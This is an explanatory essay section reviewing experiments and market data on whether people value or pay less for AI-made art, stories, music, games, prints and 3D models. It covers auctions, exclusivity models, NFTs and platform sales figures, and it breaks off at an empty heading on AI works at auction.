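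**judged human = β × favourite + the respondent's general tendency + the picture's general appearance + error**

Here *favourite* is 1 for the picture a respondent liked best and 0 for the others. The estimate of β was 22.1 percentage points. It was almost the same for AI-made favourites (21.8) as for human-made ones (22.4), and positive for each of the 50 pictures. It was 22.6 among respondents who had seen none of the pictures before, so people were not just recognising famous paintings.

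Respondents could not tell who had made a picture by whether they liked it. AI pictures made up 52% of the test and 56% of the favourites. Among respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80% of those who did so believed that a human had made it. Among those with the highest opinion of AI art, 60% chose an AI picture, and 56% of those who did so believed that a human had made it. The respondents were readers of one blog who had chosen to take a difficult test, so the exact percentages may not apply to other people or other pictures.

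Poems give a similar result. In *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) asked people to rate five poems by human poets, including Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson, and five by ChatGPT 3.5. A group of 230 people who did not know who had written each poem rated the AI poems 5.30 out of 7 for quality on average and the human poems 4.18. They guessed that a human had written 61% of the AI poems and 55% of the human ones. Chen and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that each extra point for quality went with a rise of 11.5 percentage points in the chance that the reader would guess that a human wrote the poem.

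People can prefer AI work and still mark it down for being AI work. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg showed this in an experiment with 1,682 adults, which used three stories by people and three by ChatGPT, some with false labels about who wrote them. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that readers preferred the AI stories on average, but also preferred stories they believed a person had written. The AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026). That advantage is about as large as the penalty Raj and colleagues found for an AI label, though the two studies used different stories and readers.

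### Does belief cause liking, or liking belief?

Label experiments show that belief affects liking, because researchers assign the labels at random. Beliefs that people form themselves may have the same effect. Someone who suspects that a person painted a picture may enjoy it more and so choose it as a favourite. This would explain why the link between favourites and "human" answers was stronger among respondents who disliked AI art most (24.8 points) than among those who liked it most (16.6).

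Liking a work could plausibly also lead people to think a human made it. A reader moved by a poem, for example, may conclude that someone with feelings must have written it. Porter and Machery proposed this explanation for their results, and some respondents to the picture test gave similar reasons. When they mentioned beauty, soul or creativity in explaining an answer, the answer was "human" 80% of the time, but only 1.7% of explanations mentioned anything of the kind. The link between liking a work and thinking a human made it also held for the poems, which people rated before guessing who wrote them. That order doesn't rule out an effect of belief on ratings, since readers may have already suspected whether the author was human when they rated a poem.

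Two other explanations fit the data. A picture that seems full of intention may be both more likeable and more human-looking, or people may just want their answers to agree. Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment based on an older finding that a good mood makes people more satisfied with life unless someone points out what caused the mood. If people treat their pleasure as evidence of a human maker, reminding them that some of it came from elsewhere, such as background music, should weaken the link between liking a picture and thinking a human made it. The reminder should make little difference if the belief causes the liking.

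Both influences could operate at once and reinforce each other. Either way, when works are unlabeled, people give the human premium to those they believe a person made, and they tend to believe that of the works they like. The premium therefore doesn't reliably go to human work.

### What ratings can't show

Some participants may give the answer they think the researchers want. This risk is greater when people see both labels, as in Horton and colleagues' first experiment, than when each person reads one text with one label, as in Raj and colleagues' work. But participants can take even a single mention of AI as a hint about which answer the researchers want.

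Others may use a low rating as a protest. Someone who thinks AI companies have exploited artists might mark down any AI picture because of their politics, so their rating would be weak evidence of whether they value effort. Horton and colleagues found that their results held after they allowed for people's attitudes to AI, so protest is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The wording of labels may still provoke it. In their sixth experiment, they described the program as "capable of imagining and painting entirely of its own accord". De Rooij thinks that describing AI as an independent artist evokes fears of replacement, and that artists mostly use it as a material.

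Ratings also show only what people say they prefer. Even the prices in Horton and colleagues' experiments are participants' guesses about what a painting is worth, not offers to buy it. In an incentivised experiment by Martin Abel, people rated a story lower when it was labelled as AI-written but were willing to pay just as much to finish reading it.

Finally, AI has changed a lot since most of these studies. Horton and colleagues collected their data between 2017 and 2023, and de Rooij's meta-analysis stops in September 2024. This is a smaller problem for label experiments than it might seem, because the work is the same under both labels. But the participants' idea of what "AI" means may be out of date, since it was surely different in 2017, before most of them had used a chatbot.

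The results of comparisons without labels depend on the age of the AI programs. Porter and Machery's poems came from ChatGPT 3.5, and the pictures in Alexander's test date from 2024 or earlier. Newer systems can also do better when people train them on a particular writer. In the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), a researcher on a study of literary imitation explains that readers with graduate training in writing usually preferred human prose to that of a model given instructions and a few examples. After the researchers trained a model further on an author's books, even these experts preferred the AI version.

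## Do people pay less for work they know AI made?

In the survey behind *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by people than for AI work, but they didn't have to spend any money. Economists test such claims with incentivised experiments, in which participants' choices have real consequences. For example, someone who says a print is worth £6 may have to buy it.

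People using real money may still understate what they would pay. A shopper who would pay up to £6 has good reason to start by offering £3, so researchers need rules that make bargaining pointless.

### The second-price auction

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a print is worth £6 to one bidder. The table shows how three different bids would turn out for her, depending on the highest bid from anyone else.

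| Highest rival bid | She bids £3 | She bids £6 | She bids £8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4 | No print, no payment | Wins, pays £4, gains £2 | Wins, pays £4, gains £2 |
| £7 | No print, no payment | No print, no payment | Wins, pays £7, loses £1 |

Her bid decides whether she wins, but if she does, she pays a price set by someone else's bid. If she bids £3, she doesn't get the print for any less, and she misses it at prices between £3 and £6, which she would have been glad to pay. If she bids £8, she wins more often only when the price is above £6, which she would regret paying. Whatever the others bid, she can't do better than bid £6, so her bid shows the most she is willing to pay.

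The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method works the same way without rival bidders. A participant states the most she would pay, and a computer draws a price at random. If the price is below her maximum, she buys at that price, and otherwise she keeps her money. Understating her maximum can't lower the price.

### Art prints and poetry mugs

In *Valuing AI Art* (2024), Lane, Pickard and Walker planned a series of second-price auctions in which students at Newcastle University would bid on small art prints. They wanted human and AI pictures that nobody could tell apart and that people liked about equally. They started with 100 public-domain pictures by human artists, leaving out signed and famous ones, and 100 pictures from the image generator Midjourney.

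In a first online survey, students estimated the chance that a person had made each picture. They did only slightly better than guessing. Their estimates missed by 43.5 percentage points on average, while answering "50%" every time would have missed by 50. The researchers planned to keep only pictures whose average estimate was statistically indistinguishable from 50%. A second group of students, who didn't know the sources, would say what they would pay for a print of each remaining picture. The researchers would then choose ten human pictures, spread evenly across the price range, and the ten AI pictures closest to them in price. A third group would rate how appealing the final pictures were, so that the analysis could adjust for any remaining difference in appeal.

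The plan called for 240 bidders in four equal groups. Two groups would bid on the AI prints and two on the human prints, and only one group in each pair would be told the source. This design can separate a penalty for AI work from a bonus for human work, and it doesn't require lying to bidders. Its weakness is that bidders who aren't told the source may assume a person made the prints, as people seem to have done with Horton and colleagues' unlabelled images.

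Each student bid against three others on ten prints. Only one auction, picked at random afterwards, counted, so students had no reason to save money for later prints. The researchers explained in advance why the best strategy was to bid exactly what a print was worth to them, and gave everyone a practice exercise.

Lane, Pickard and Walker titled the resulting 2025 working paper *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production*, but indifference is hard to establish with groups of 60. Bids from people who knew the source had a standard deviation of £2.33, according to *Valuing AI Art* (2026), the plan for a follow-up. With 60 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about £1.20, or half a standard deviation. If the AI label lowered bids by as many standard deviations as it lowered ratings in Raj and colleagues' research,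 bids would fall by about 56p, and an experiment of this size would detect that only about one time in four.

The same three researchers ran the follow-up with Timo Heinrich. Hamburg University of Technology announced the working paper on 23 July in *A Silver Lining?* (2026) but didn't give the result. The registered plan describes only the design. The team planned to recruit 1,068 people from the general population, with at least 252 in each of four groups. Two groups would bid on art prints, and two on mugs printed with haiku. The human pictures came from art students, a university library's archives and the Kunsthalle Bremen, a German art museum. The human haiku came from Project Gutenberg, and the chatbot Claude wrote the other haiku. Each participant would have £12 to bid with.

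With these larger groups, the researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, or about 58p. But every bidder knows the source, so the researchers can't tell a penalty for AI from a bonus for people. The design also compares bids on different objects, so the result depends on how well the researchers matched those objects.

### Paying to finish a story

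In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans a short story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. Everyone first read a short biography of the author Jason Brown. Half were then told that ChatGPT had written the story in Brown's style, while the rest were left to assume that Brown had written it. Both groups read the same version, which GPT-4 had written.

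The story stopped as the professor began to answer a student's email. Participants then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes, up to six, they would spend transcribing text for it. A randomly drawn amount of money or work decided whether they got to read on.

The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, and readers found it more predictable and less authentic. But the average amount of money they offered differed between the groups by only 0.2 cents, out of about 18 cents, and the average amount of work by only 0.04 minutes. The AI group spent about 2% less time reading, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

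Afterwards, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for human writing than for AI writing. In this group, people who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than people who didn't, yet they offered about the same amount of money and work. Asked why they would pay more for human writing, 81% said it was more meaningful and 64% said they cared about writers' livelihoods. Offering more in the experiment wouldn't have helped writers, because the money came out of participants' bonuses and no writer would have received it.

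The results don't rule out a link between people's opinions of AI writing and what they pay for it. Participants who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more on average. If the label's effect on ratings had carried over to money at the same rate, offers would have fallen by about 1.3 cents. Abel and Johnson could rule out only a fall of more than 0.18 standard deviations, which their figures suggest is roughly 2.5 cents, so they could have missed a 1.3-cent penalty. They did show that any penalty was small, and much smaller than people's statements about human writing might suggest.

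The experiment also asked people to pay when they were halfway through a story and may have wanted to know how it ended, regardless of who wrote it. Abel and Johnson acknowledge that an AI label might matter more when someone is deciding whether to start reading.

### Songs and computer games

The results for music are different. *When Music is Made by AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) reports three studies of German-speaking listeners. The first surveyed 2,000 people in 2018 and 2021, before most of them had used generative AI, and found no clear rejection of AI-composed music. The second, in 2024, had 425 participants and used electronic dance music. Telling listeners that AI had made the songs did not lower their ratings, whether or not the songs had vocals.

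The third study had 1,248 participants, all regular listeners of pop or electronic dance music. The researchers varied both whether a song was made by AI or a human and whether listeners knew. When listeners didn't know, they slightly preferred the AI songs and were willing to pay as much for them as for the human ones. When they knew AI was involved, they were less inclined to hear the songs again and less willing to pay for them. In ProMarket, the researchers write that pop listeners account for most of this drop.

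The difference between genres may arise because a pop song often seems to be about the singer's own life, while dance music has been openly electronic for decades. Pop listeners may feel that they have lost the person behind the song when they learn that AI made it. This is a guess, and the genres differ in other ways too. The ProMarket article doesn't make clear whether listeners really had to pay what they offered. If they didn't, the fall in willingness to pay is a stated preference, and it conflicts less with auction results.

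The largest test with real payments, Conlon and Schwardmann's *Creative destruction* (2026), used computer games. People designed small games by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. For other games, an AI working by itself wrote one set of instructions for the same agent. Buyers tried each game, then used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method to state what they would pay to play it for at least a minute instead of a plain black-and-white version. The three studies together had 1,025 participants, including 180 professionals such as graphic designers and game developers.

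In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for games designed by the AI alone and 37 cents for games designed by people. They also offered more for the AI's games than for those designed by professionals, though the gap was smaller. Knowing who had designed each game made almost no difference. Across the studies, buyers who didn't know offered 6.8 cents more for AI games than for human ones, and buyers who did know offered 6.0 cents more. Those who didn't know couldn't tell AI games from human ones. Those who did know hadn't overlooked the label, since they remembered the designer correctly for 93% of games.

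Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether buyers would pay more to support a person. They told some buyers that the human designer would receive what they offered for the game, and others that the designer's pay would not depend on their offer. The two groups' offers didn't differ detectably, which counts against the idea that Abel and Johnson would have found a human premium if the money had gone to a writer.

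But an AI agent wrote all the code even for the human games in this experiment. The amateurs wrote about 60 words of instructions per game, and the professionals wrote 89. The label therefore showed whether a person had directed the AI, not whether a person had built the game. Buyers who value human workmanship would have found little of it in either kind of game.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement may be statistical noise. If the label lowers payments by a fifth of a standard deviation, about as much as it lowers ratings, many experiments will be too small to detect it. Even the games experiment may be too small. Its published figures are compatible with a penalty of up to about seven cents for AI games when buyers know who designed them, which is roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. If noise is the explanation, larger experiments should find a modest penalty fairly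 consistently, and combining the existing ones should reveal it too. The null results don't prove that people don't care, but they do make a large penalty unlikely for stories and games like these.

The goods were also cheap. Few people would grow attached to a one-minute game or the second half of a story by a stranger. If human origin matters mainly for keepsakes, the penalty should be larger for things people expect to keep for years or give to someone they love, as Fuchs and colleagues found with handmade gifts. The penalty should also be a larger share of the price. The Newcastle prints were objects to keep, but they were small, and the bidders had no connection with the artists. A better test would be to sell the same print to some people as decoration for a student room and to others as a wedding present.

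A related idea is that people who consume a work pay mostly for its quality, while people who own one also pay for its provenance. A story can entertain a reader no matter who wrote it, but an owner has an object that may carry a trace of its maker, and can tell visitors where it came from. This predicts that people will pay less for prints and mugs they know AI made, but not for stories, games or songs. The results so far look more like the reverse, since people paid less to listen to AI songs, while the students who bid for prints were apparently indifferent. The idea could still be right if the print auctions were too small to detect a difference, or if pop fans feel they have a relationship with a singer even when they own nothing. Imas and Mandel's results for single-copy prints also suggest that human origin can matter to owners when the work is exclusive.

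Buyers may also need to see both kinds of work before they care about the difference. The Newcastle bidders saw only human prints or only AI prints, and Abel and Johnson's readers each saw one story with one author, so nothing reminded them of what the other kind offers. If comparison matters, AI work should lose value when it is sold beside human work. Columbia Business School, drawing on research by Horton and colleagues, similarly suggests that artists may be able to protect their prices by stressing the contrast with AI, though the contrast didn't reliably raise estimated prices in those experiments. The best evidence against this explanation is the games experiment, where many buyers saw both kinds with clear labels and still didn't value the AI games less. But AI had coded all the games, which weakens that evidence.

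It may matter more whether buyers can judge the work before they pay. The bidders had looked at the prints, the readers had read half the story and the players had tried the games. If buyers care about a human maker only as evidence of quality, they should penalise AI mostly when they pay before seeing the work. Crowdfunding fits this, because backers pay for things that don't exist yet. *How to Disclose?* (2026) reports that projects raised less when their creators disclosed using AI, and that heavier use made people less willing to pledge because they thought the creator less competent. The music result doesn't fit, since those listeners had heard the songs and still offered less once they knew AI had made them. A variant of Abel and Johnson's design could test the idea by asking some people to pay before the first sentence and others at the halfway point. If the AI label lowers only the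 early offers, readers were using the author's identity to predict how good the story would be. If it lowers both equally, they care about who wrote the story for some other reason.

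## Does AI weaken the value of owning something rare?

The print auctions and story experiments varied who had made a work, or whether buyers knew who made it, but not how many other people could have it. A buyer who doesn't mind that AI made a print may still mind that anyone else can get one much like it. In that case AI would reduce the exclusivity premium.

### Wanting what others cannot have

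Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, propose that people enjoy owning a thing more when someone else wants it badly and can't get it. For two people, their formula amounts to this:

**uᵢ = vᵢ + α × max(vⱼ − vᵢ, 0)**

The total value of the thing to its owner, *i*, is *uᵢ*. The first term, *vᵢ*, is what it is worth to her for her own enjoyment, and *vⱼ* is what it would be worth to another person, *j*, who has to go without. The bracket is how much more *j* would enjoy it than she does, or zero if he would enjoy it less. The weight α measures how much she cares about that difference. It is at least 0 and below 1, because if α were above 1, she would value the thing less as she came to like it more. In a larger group, the formula counts only the person with the greatest unmet desire, though a more general version also includes the average.

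Suppose Ann would get $10 of enjoyment from a print, Ben would get $16, and α is 0.5. If Ben can't have one, the print is worth $13 to Ann, which is her own $10 plus half of the $6 difference. It is worth only $10 to her if Ben would get just $8 of enjoyment from it, or if he gets his own copy and so no longer wants hers. Ann therefore isn't treating Ben's interest as a sign that the print is good, since that sign would be just as strong after he had bought one.

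Unlike showing off, this doesn't require anyone to know what Ann owns. A fake diamond that fools every guest is good enough for display, but hardly anyone wants a fake diamond and can't get one, so the formula gives a reason to want a real one even in private. The formula also implies that rarity isn't enough. A toddler's drawing is unique, but it has no exclusivity premium if nobody else would enjoy it more than its owner does.

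A seller can earn more by turning away the customer who would pay the most. Suppose three buyers would get $4, $4 and $10 of enjoyment from a good. A seller who knew this could charge each buyer that amount and collect $18. With α at 0.9, refusing the third buyer makes the good worth $9.40 to each of the other two, so the seller collects $18.80 from two sales.

### Experiments with T-shirts and prints

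In the first of four experiments, 118 people came to a laboratory in groups of four, six or eight and were offered a T-shirt made for the study. In some groups everyone could buy one, while in others the experimenter rolled a die and barred between one and three people, depending on group size. Everyone still allowed to buy then stated the most they would pay, under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method. There were enough shirts for everyone, so they weren't competing. The median offer was $2.50 when everyone could buy and $5 when some people were barred.

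In the second experiment, with 274 people, Imas and Madarász auctioned a single T-shirt to the highest bidder, who paid their own bid. They estimated from the bids that the shirt would fetch $1.70 on average when all four people in a group could bid and $4.04 when only three could, even though people with fewer rivals can usually bid less. In another version, they barred the people who had said they wanted the shirt least, and bids stayed closer to normal. The formula predicts this because nobody outside the auction wanted the shirt more than the winner did. But the difference between the two kinds of exclusion was statistically clear only in groups of six.

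The last two experiments took place online and sold a print of a painting by one of the researchers. In the third experiment, 446 buyers made offers for situations in which one, two or three other people each had a 50% chance of losing the opportunity to buy. Some buyers knew that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did. They offered $3.67 on average when one person was at risk and 68 cents more when three were. Buyers who knew that the others wanted it no more than they did offered about the same amount however many people were at risk.

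In the fourth experiment, 100 people said what they would pay if all of them could buy and what they would pay if a computer randomly barred 40 of them. The median offer rose from $4 to $6 when some were barred, with 53% of people offering more, 25% the same and 22% less.

These results rule out several simpler explanations. Because a die or a computer chose whom to bar, buyers couldn't infer anything about quality from the exclusion. The auctions always sold one shirt, so a change in the number of owners can't explain the higher bids there. Online buyers were anonymous and had nobody to impress. They also made their offers before the computer chose anyone, so they weren't paying out of relief at having escaped exclusion.

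The online buyers compared the situations side by side, and some may have thought that each one called for a different offer. The third experiment included a check on this. Buyers who knew that the others were less keen saw the same three situations and barely changed their offers. The fourth experiment had no such check. Imas has since written that willingness to pay roughly doubled among anonymous buyers, but the doubling comes from the first laboratory study, where people could see that the experimenter was barring others. In the fourth study, which was fully anonymous, the median rose by half.

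### One print or many

In Imas's later experiment with Graelin Mandel, being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made prints but just 21% to the value of AI-generated ones. The prints were described as involving AI to different degrees.

Imas doesn't give the prints' starting values, so those in the table are assumptions. The human-made print starts at $20, its assumed value to a buyer when it is one of many, and the AI print is shown with two different starting values.

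| Print | One of many | Only copy | Exclusivity premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made | $20.00 | $28.80 | $8.80 |
| AI-generated, same starting value | $20.00 | $24.20 | $4.20 |
| AI-generated, starting 20% lower | $16.00 | $19.36 | $3.36 |

With the lower starting value, the gap between the human and AI prints grows from $4 to $9.44 when each is the only copy. An experiment using only prints from large editions could therefore underestimate by more than half what buyers would pay for human origin. But AI doesn't remove the exclusivity premium in any of these cases.

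The result's reliability is uncertain because Imas's essay gives the percentages without the number of bidders, the bidding rules or a margin of error. A difference between two premiums is also harder to measure than either premium. If different people bid in each condition and their bids vary by similar percentages, reliably detecting the 23-point difference would take about seven times as many bidders per condition as detecting the 44% premium. The direction is plausible, but a repeat of the experiment could easily produce a ratio other than two to one.

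Imas and Mandel think that people see anything AI helped to make as reproducible, whatever the seller says about the edition. That fits the earlier model, in which exclusion adds nothing to a good's value if the people shut out can get a perfect substitute for the same price or less, and adds less if they can easily get a close one. Someone who misses the only copy of an AI print can generate a similar picture within a minute, while someone who misses a human artist's print has to hope that the artist makes another.

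Copying can't be the full explanation, though, because a scanner copies a human-made print just as easily. Buyers may care more about whether the artist or AI can keep producing works as good as the one they own. *Unlimited Editions* (2025) argues, without testing the claim, that art can hold value because a person can make only so much in a lifetime. An image generator has no such limit, so it can keep producing comparable images even if the owner of one image destroys every other copy of it.

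In the formula, exclusion is worth less if the people shut out don't much want the thing, and label studies suggest that many people like AI work less. This could instead explain why the premium fell from 44% to 21%, but only if buyers think the AI label puts other people off more than it puts them off. If the label cut everyone's enjoyment of a print by a fifth, Ann's own enjoyment and her pleasure in Ben's unmet desire would both fall by a fifth, and the percentage premium would stay the same. It is possible that buyers see others as more put off, since someone bidding for an AI print may well assume that most people are fussier.

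Two changes to the experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could tell some bidders that the program behind the print no longer exists, which should raise the premium if reproducibility is the problem. They could tell others how many people had asked to buy the print, which should raise the premium if the problem is that bidders assume few people want it.

### Making free images scarce

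A gallery can promise to print only ten copies of an AI picture, as photographers have long done with negatives that could produce thousands. But everyone else can still make similar pictures.

In April 2026 the New York gallery Danziger offered a version of Ansel Adams's 1941 photograph *Moonrise, Hernandez, New Mexico* that the gallery's owner had colourised with AI. According to The Art Newspaper (2026), it came in three sizes, in editions of ten, at $6,000, $8,000 and $10,000. The Ansel Adams Gallery was asking over $100,000 for prints of *Moonrise*. Danziger's prices suggest that its owner thought an AI-altered image could sell as a luxury if he kept the edition small. But these are asking prices, and both Adams and the photograph were already famous, so they are weak evidence of whether a numbered edition would add value to an AI image with no such history.

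Sellers also gain less from limiting supply when copies are free. In Imas and Madarász's fourth experiment, barring 40 of the 100 buyers raised the seller's maximum profit only if each print cost about $2 or more to supply. A digital file costs almost nothing to supply, so a seller with the same buyers would have earned at least as much by letting everyone buy.

A seller can make an item scarce by limiting how long it is sold instead of how many copies are made. *Enhancing the authenticity of AI-designed souvenirs* reports two preliminary studies and four experiments in which people found AI-designed souvenirs less authentic and less desirable than human-designed ones. People found an AI-designed souvenir more authentic, and were more willing to buy it, when they were told that it was available only for a limited time or that someone had verified it.

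It is odd that a purchase deadline makes a souvenir seem more authentic, since the deadline has nothing to do with who designed it. Perhaps people associate short runs with small workshops, or with a particular visit to a place. If so, the deadline works partly by suggesting where the souvenir came from, and the effect might fade once every AI-designed souvenir has a deadline. A deadline also excludes only people who are slow to decide. The effect on sales is uncertain too, because these studies measured whether people said they would buy, not whether they did.

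Copies don't always reduce the value of an original. In *Superfluous Copyright and The Norm of Authenticity*, Schuster and Holden (2026) studied collectible cards that publishers had reprinted. They found that reprints raised the prices of the authentic cards, based partly on comparing price changes for cards with and without reprints. They think this is because collectors strongly prefer the genuine item and reprints advertise it.

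Imas and Madarász's formula allows for this. A reprint may make more people want the original card without satisfying that desire, so the owner's exclusivity premium grows. AI imitations of a well-known painter's work could likewise raise the premium on the painter's own canvases. The effect would be weaker for an AI image, because buyers have little reason to treat one copy of the file as genuine and the rest as reprints.

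### Tokens for images that anyone can copy

Non-fungible tokens (NFTs) were an attempt to create a genuine copy of a digital file. An NFT is an entry on a blockchain, a shared public record, that records who owns a token linked to an image or other item. Anyone can still view and save the image, but only one person at a time holds the token. In *Artificial Authenticity*, Adler (2023) compares this with the traditional art market, where people also pay vast sums for originals although others can download or 3D-print identical copies. Adler argues that both markets depend on a sharp division between original and copy.

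NFTs come close to separating exclusivity from quality, because the owner sees the same picture as everyone else. They also show a limit of the formula, which bases the premium on how much other people would enjoy having the thing and doesn't count resale profits as enjoyment. If people would want a token only to resell it, the formula gives it no exclusivity premium, however few there are. Some buyers wanted to support an artist or belong to a group of owners, but others were betting that the price would rise.

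NFT sales soared in 2021 and collapsed in 2022. Each existing token was as scarce after the crash as before, so guaranteed sole ownership was not enough to hold up its price. The crash doesn't show that people had stopped caring about exclusivity, because it also drove out buyers who only wanted to resell, and the cryptocurrencies many of them paid with fell at the same time. AI can't explain how the slump began, because it was under way before image generators came into wide use.

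The bidders in Imas and Mandel's experiment were buying a physical print, whereas most NFT buyers got only the ownership record. Each token could be unique, but sellers couldn't keep unique tokens scarce because anyone could create new ones for almost any picture. Someone selling one-off AI images has the same difficulty, because the next seller can offer a thousand more images that are also one of a kind.

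## What do sales in online marketplaces and art auctions show?

In the payment experiments, researchers chose the goods, made sure buyers noticed the label, and mostly sold things worth a few pounds or less. Marketplaces and auctions have far more buyers, who spend their own money on things they went looking for. But nobody assigns the labels at random there, so AI work may also differ from human work in price, quality or how easily buyers find it.

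### Stock images

Journalists, bloggers and businesses buy stock images to illustrate articles and brochures. Until December 2022, one of the largest stock image sites sold only pictures made without generative AI. It then began to accept AI images, provided that sellers labelled them, but kept them out of "branded" content, such as pictures showing Starbucks or Tesla products, mainly because of copyright worries. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, used that exception as a comparison group. They treated each of 1,841 search keywords as a small market, 395 of them branded, and estimated the effect of AI like this:

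**effect = change in markets open to AI − change in markets closed to AI**

The subtraction removes anything that affected both kinds of market, such as a general rise in demand for pictures. It works only if both kinds would have followed the same trend without AI. They can start at different levels, and here they did, with 82% of new images selling in branded markets and 24% in the others.

| Outcome per month | Estimated effect of admitting AI |
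|---|---|
| Active sellers | Up 88% (about 940) |
| Sellers not using AI | Down 23% (about 230) |
| New images | Up 78% (about 4,900) |
| New images made without AI | Down about 800 |
| Total sales | Up 39% |

Sales of non-AI images fell substantially, so AI images took some customers from photographers and illustrators as well as attracting new ones. The AI images weren't cheaper, because the site charges the same for every picture. Buyers could see the labels and filter AI images out of their searches. They could have chosen human-made images at no extra cost, which suggests that not many of them cared much about human origin.

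The loss of 800 images is only about 13% of what sellers had been producing, while 23% of non-AI sellers left, so those who left were probably less productive than average. Goldberg thinks they were also not as good as those who stayed. "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave," he said in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025). Those who stayed had more competition. Sales grew by half as much as supply, which implies that the average new image's chance of selling fell by roughly a fifth. In small niche markets, production shifted almost entirely to AI.

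Buyers seem to have gained. New images became 28% to 35% more varied, depending on the measure, and about 2% better on a quality score. The score comes from a program that Goldberg and Lam trained on sales from before AI arrived to predict which pictures would sell. The program is only moderately accurate, ranking a sold picture above an unsold one about 72% of the time. Goldberg and Lam didn't calculate the total benefit to consumers, and the 39% rise in sales doesn't translate directly into money. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, so some may just have used more of what they had already paid for.

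Artists can sell in several markets, which weakens the comparison. If photographers driven out of the "tennis ball" market started photographing branded shoes, they would have raised output in the comparison group and made AI's effect on non-AI work look larger than it was. The fixed price also weakens the comparison as a measure of a human premium, because a photographer who thought some customers would pay double for a real photograph had no way to charge them more.

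### 3D models

CGTrader sells digital 3D models for games, films, architectural drawings and 3D printing. According to its *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026), AI-generated models made up 17.6% of uploads between June 2025 and May 2026, but only 2.6% of purchases and 1.1% of revenue. This appears to be the opposite of what happened with stock images.

The company attributes the gap to quality. In its customer survey, 20% had tried AI models and found them not good enough, 7% used them only with heavy editing and 5% said they worked well. In *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’* (Rogelberg, 2026), its chief executive, Dalia Lasaite, says that buyers want high quality and so "tend to prefer human-created 3D models, at least at this point". This is plausible for such a technical product, because a model for printing has to be watertight and correctly scaled or the print fails, while a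 stock image of an angry driver only has to look right. Only about 4% of print customers said that AI models worked well.

But much of the gap between uploads and purchases may have nothing to do with buyers' opinions. Customers choose from the whole catalogue of more than two million models, most of them uploaded before AI models appeared. CGTrader reports that supply grew by 18.5% over the year. If that means the total number of listings, and few were deleted, the year's new models made up about 16% of the catalogue by the end. AI models were 17.6% of those new models, so they would be a little under 3% of everything on sale, close to their 2.6% share of purchases. AI's share of purchases also rose from about 1% to about 3.5% during the year, much as one would expect if AI models were accumulating in the catalogue and selling about as often as the others.

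The difference in price is harder to dismiss. The average AI-generated 3D model sold for about 42% of the price of the average human-made one, based on their shares of purchases and revenue. That could reflect a premium for human work, but it could equally reflect lower quality or a concentration of AI models in cheap categories such as furniture. Telling these apart would require comparing AI and human-made models of the same kind with the same quality rating, and CGTrader hasn't published those figures.

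CGTrader earns money from its designers' work, so it has an interest in telling them that their work is holding its value. In CGPress's *Artists report sales of 3D models are falling* (2026), various artists said their sales on CGTrader and a rival site, TurboSquid, had dropped significantly. CGTrader's own figures are consistent with these reports. The number of models sold rose by 5.1%, but average prices fell by 9.7%. If that average is based on the prices customers paid, total revenue fell by about 5% and revenue per listing by about a fifth.

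### Songs

AI accounts for a larger share of new work in music than in 3D models, but a smaller share of use. The Apple Music figures come from an interview with the service's head, Oliver Schusser, reported in AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*. The Deezer figures come from the company's announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

| Service | AI share of new work | AI share of use |
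|---|---|---|
| CGTrader, June 2025 to May 2026 | 17.6% | 2.6% of purchases |
| Apple Music, April 2026 | More than a third | Less than 0.5% of listening |
| Deezer, October 2026 | More than half on peak days (nearly 90,000 tracks a day) | 1% to 3% of streams |

Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning someone faked the plays to collect royalties. If the same proportion held in 2026, genuine listening to AI music would be as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams, which is close to Apple's figure.

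Competition and limited exposure also reduce listening to AI songs, so their small share of listening isn't a reliable measure of what listeners think of AI music. New songs compete with decades of recordings, and new human songs also get much less listening than their share of uploads would suggest. Streaming services also make AI songs hard to come across. Deezer removes the ones it detects from automatic recommendations and leaves them out of its playlists. *Spotify verbannt im laufenden Jahr 50 Millionen KI-Tracks aus Empfehlungen* (Schlinger, 2026) reports that Spotify dropped 50 million tracks it thought were probably AI-made from its recommendations in 2026.

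Many listeners don't know what they are hearing either. In a survey for Deezer, 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Yet of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one such track. The comparison is loose because these were different groups of people. The 57% figure is also possible even if AI-generated tracks are a tiny share of the music people save. If 0.4% of saved tracks were AI-generated, someone with 200 saved tracks would have about a 55% chance (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰) of having at least one.

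Deezer plans to let users hide AI music from search results by the end of 2026. In its surveys, 45% of streaming users in 2025 and 41% in 2026 said they would like to filter it out. The number who turn the filter on will be only slightly better evidence than the surveys, because flicking a switch takes almost no effort.

### AI works at auction

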